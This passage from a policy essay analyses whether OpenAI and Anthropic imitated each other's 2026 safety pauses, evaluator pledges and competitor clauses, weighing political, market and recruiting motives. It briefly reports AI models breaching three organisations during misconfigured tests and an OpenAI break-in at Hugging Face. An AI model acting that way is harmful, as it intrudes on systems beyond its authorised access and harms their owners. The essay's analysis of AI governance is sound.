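OpenAI's conduct in August fits its stated reasons. It was already slowing down when Anthropic, its closest rival, declined to do the same, and it still kept its largest planned run on hold. A developer that only copied others would probably have sped up again. OpenAI also let research runs resume when they met its new security requirements, whereas a developer pausing in response to a rival would have tied the restart to what the rival did next.

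Anthropic's August measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, since the measures became public 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic's own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, so halting such tests was an obvious fix that it might have made anyway.

The pledge on evaluators is the clearest case of one developer following another. Anthropic made a specific promise that it could keep on its own, and OpenAI promised the same within days. The Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI reason to accept more outside scrutiny, but it does not explain why OpenAI chose the same measure then. However, neither company has fully provided the promised access, so OpenAI is known to have matched mainly Anthropic's promise.

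Amodei attributed the delay in November to a higher standard of safety rather than to any incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will extend the delay if its own progress by January is unsatisfactory, a condition that does not mention rivals. Anthropic's own capabilities may explain the delay better than any column in the table, since a few weeks earlier it had said that it met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. The only prominent news from a rival was a reason against delaying, as Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before.

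Political pressure is hard to rule out as a motive because it was present throughout. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed the July petition on the pace of AI, wanted the labs to work out how to coordinate before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A company that shared his preference might slow down partly to forestall legislation. This motive is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic in November, because Amodei used the same essay to ask Congress for binding rules that went beyond the voluntary accord companies had signed with President Trump.

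Critics inside the field may also have mattered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, observed that Anthropic announced the delay while facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, formerly its closest ally.

A developer can also use safety as a pretext for slowing everyone down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading developer has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf also remarked that Amodei's concern had not been strong enough to delay the share sale.

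The November delay is some evidence against this suspicion, because Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Amodei said American frontier developers were rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the six-week delay was about half of it. Anthropic could also have used such a small lead as an excuse not to pause under the competitor provisions in its policy, but it did not. However, its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading cannot show why investors bought, but it gives no sign that they expected the delay to do serious damage.

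### Matching upwards, or an untested clause

An optimistic reading of these events is that developers copy each other's improvements as well as their lapses. Amodei described how this might work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once several have done so, he claims, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the two-developer game, a company that loses good recruits by relaxing its safeguards gains less from relaxing, so g falls. If it loses enough of them, g becomes negative and the dilemma disappears.

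Amodei stands to benefit if people believe this account, and the recruits' statements are also noisy signals. Thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. That misreading would spread stronger safeguards rather than weaker ones. He thinks the effects are usually good.

There are a few other signs of convergence. In October, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines for model behaviour around five core values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares to Anthropic's written constitution. On 30 November, OpenAI echoed calls for guardrails, according to an Axios headline (Lotz, 2026). Agreement of this kind requires little of a company, though, and two companies can reach similar conclusions without copying each other.

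Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before a much more capable model may help build its successors, while Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He has said that the 14-day wait may get longer, but the difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to accept it too.

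The less optimistic reading is that the clauses remain untested because no rival's release has yet put another developer at enough of a disadvantage. The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and OpenAI gained no customers by breaking into Hugging Face. Rivals therefore had no reason to copy the lapse and stood to gain a good deal by looking more careful. OpenAI's clause is meant for cases where a competitor sells or gives away a dangerous model with fewer restrictions, and developers have had little occasion to show how they would respond to that.

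A modest tendency to misuse the clause also might not have shown up by now. Suppose ten rival releases since April 2025 were dangerous enough for the clause to be relevant, and OpenAI had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly invoking it after each one. The probability of no invocation would still be 60 per cent. The number of relevant releases is uncertain because developers classify their models differently, but it would have to be near 60 before the absence of any invocation became strong evidence against a 5 per cent error rate.

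The untested reading seems better supported, because the developers' own failures explain most of the pauses, and only the pledge on evaluators clearly followed a rival. It doesn't rule out the optimistic reading. A developer could copy a rival's safeguards when they are easy to adopt or popular, and its lapses when they are profitable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer that accepts such a disadvantage without knowing what its rivals are doing might come to resent its restraint, whether or not those rivals were careless.

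A real test could come from a powerful downloadable model, since users can remove its protections. Amodei puts American developers at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If that holds, a Chinese company could match the Astra of September 2026 between March and September 2027. If the company released that model for download, OpenAI could argue, without misreading the release, that a rival had released a Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would still have to show that relaxing its own safeguards did not meaningfully add to the danger.
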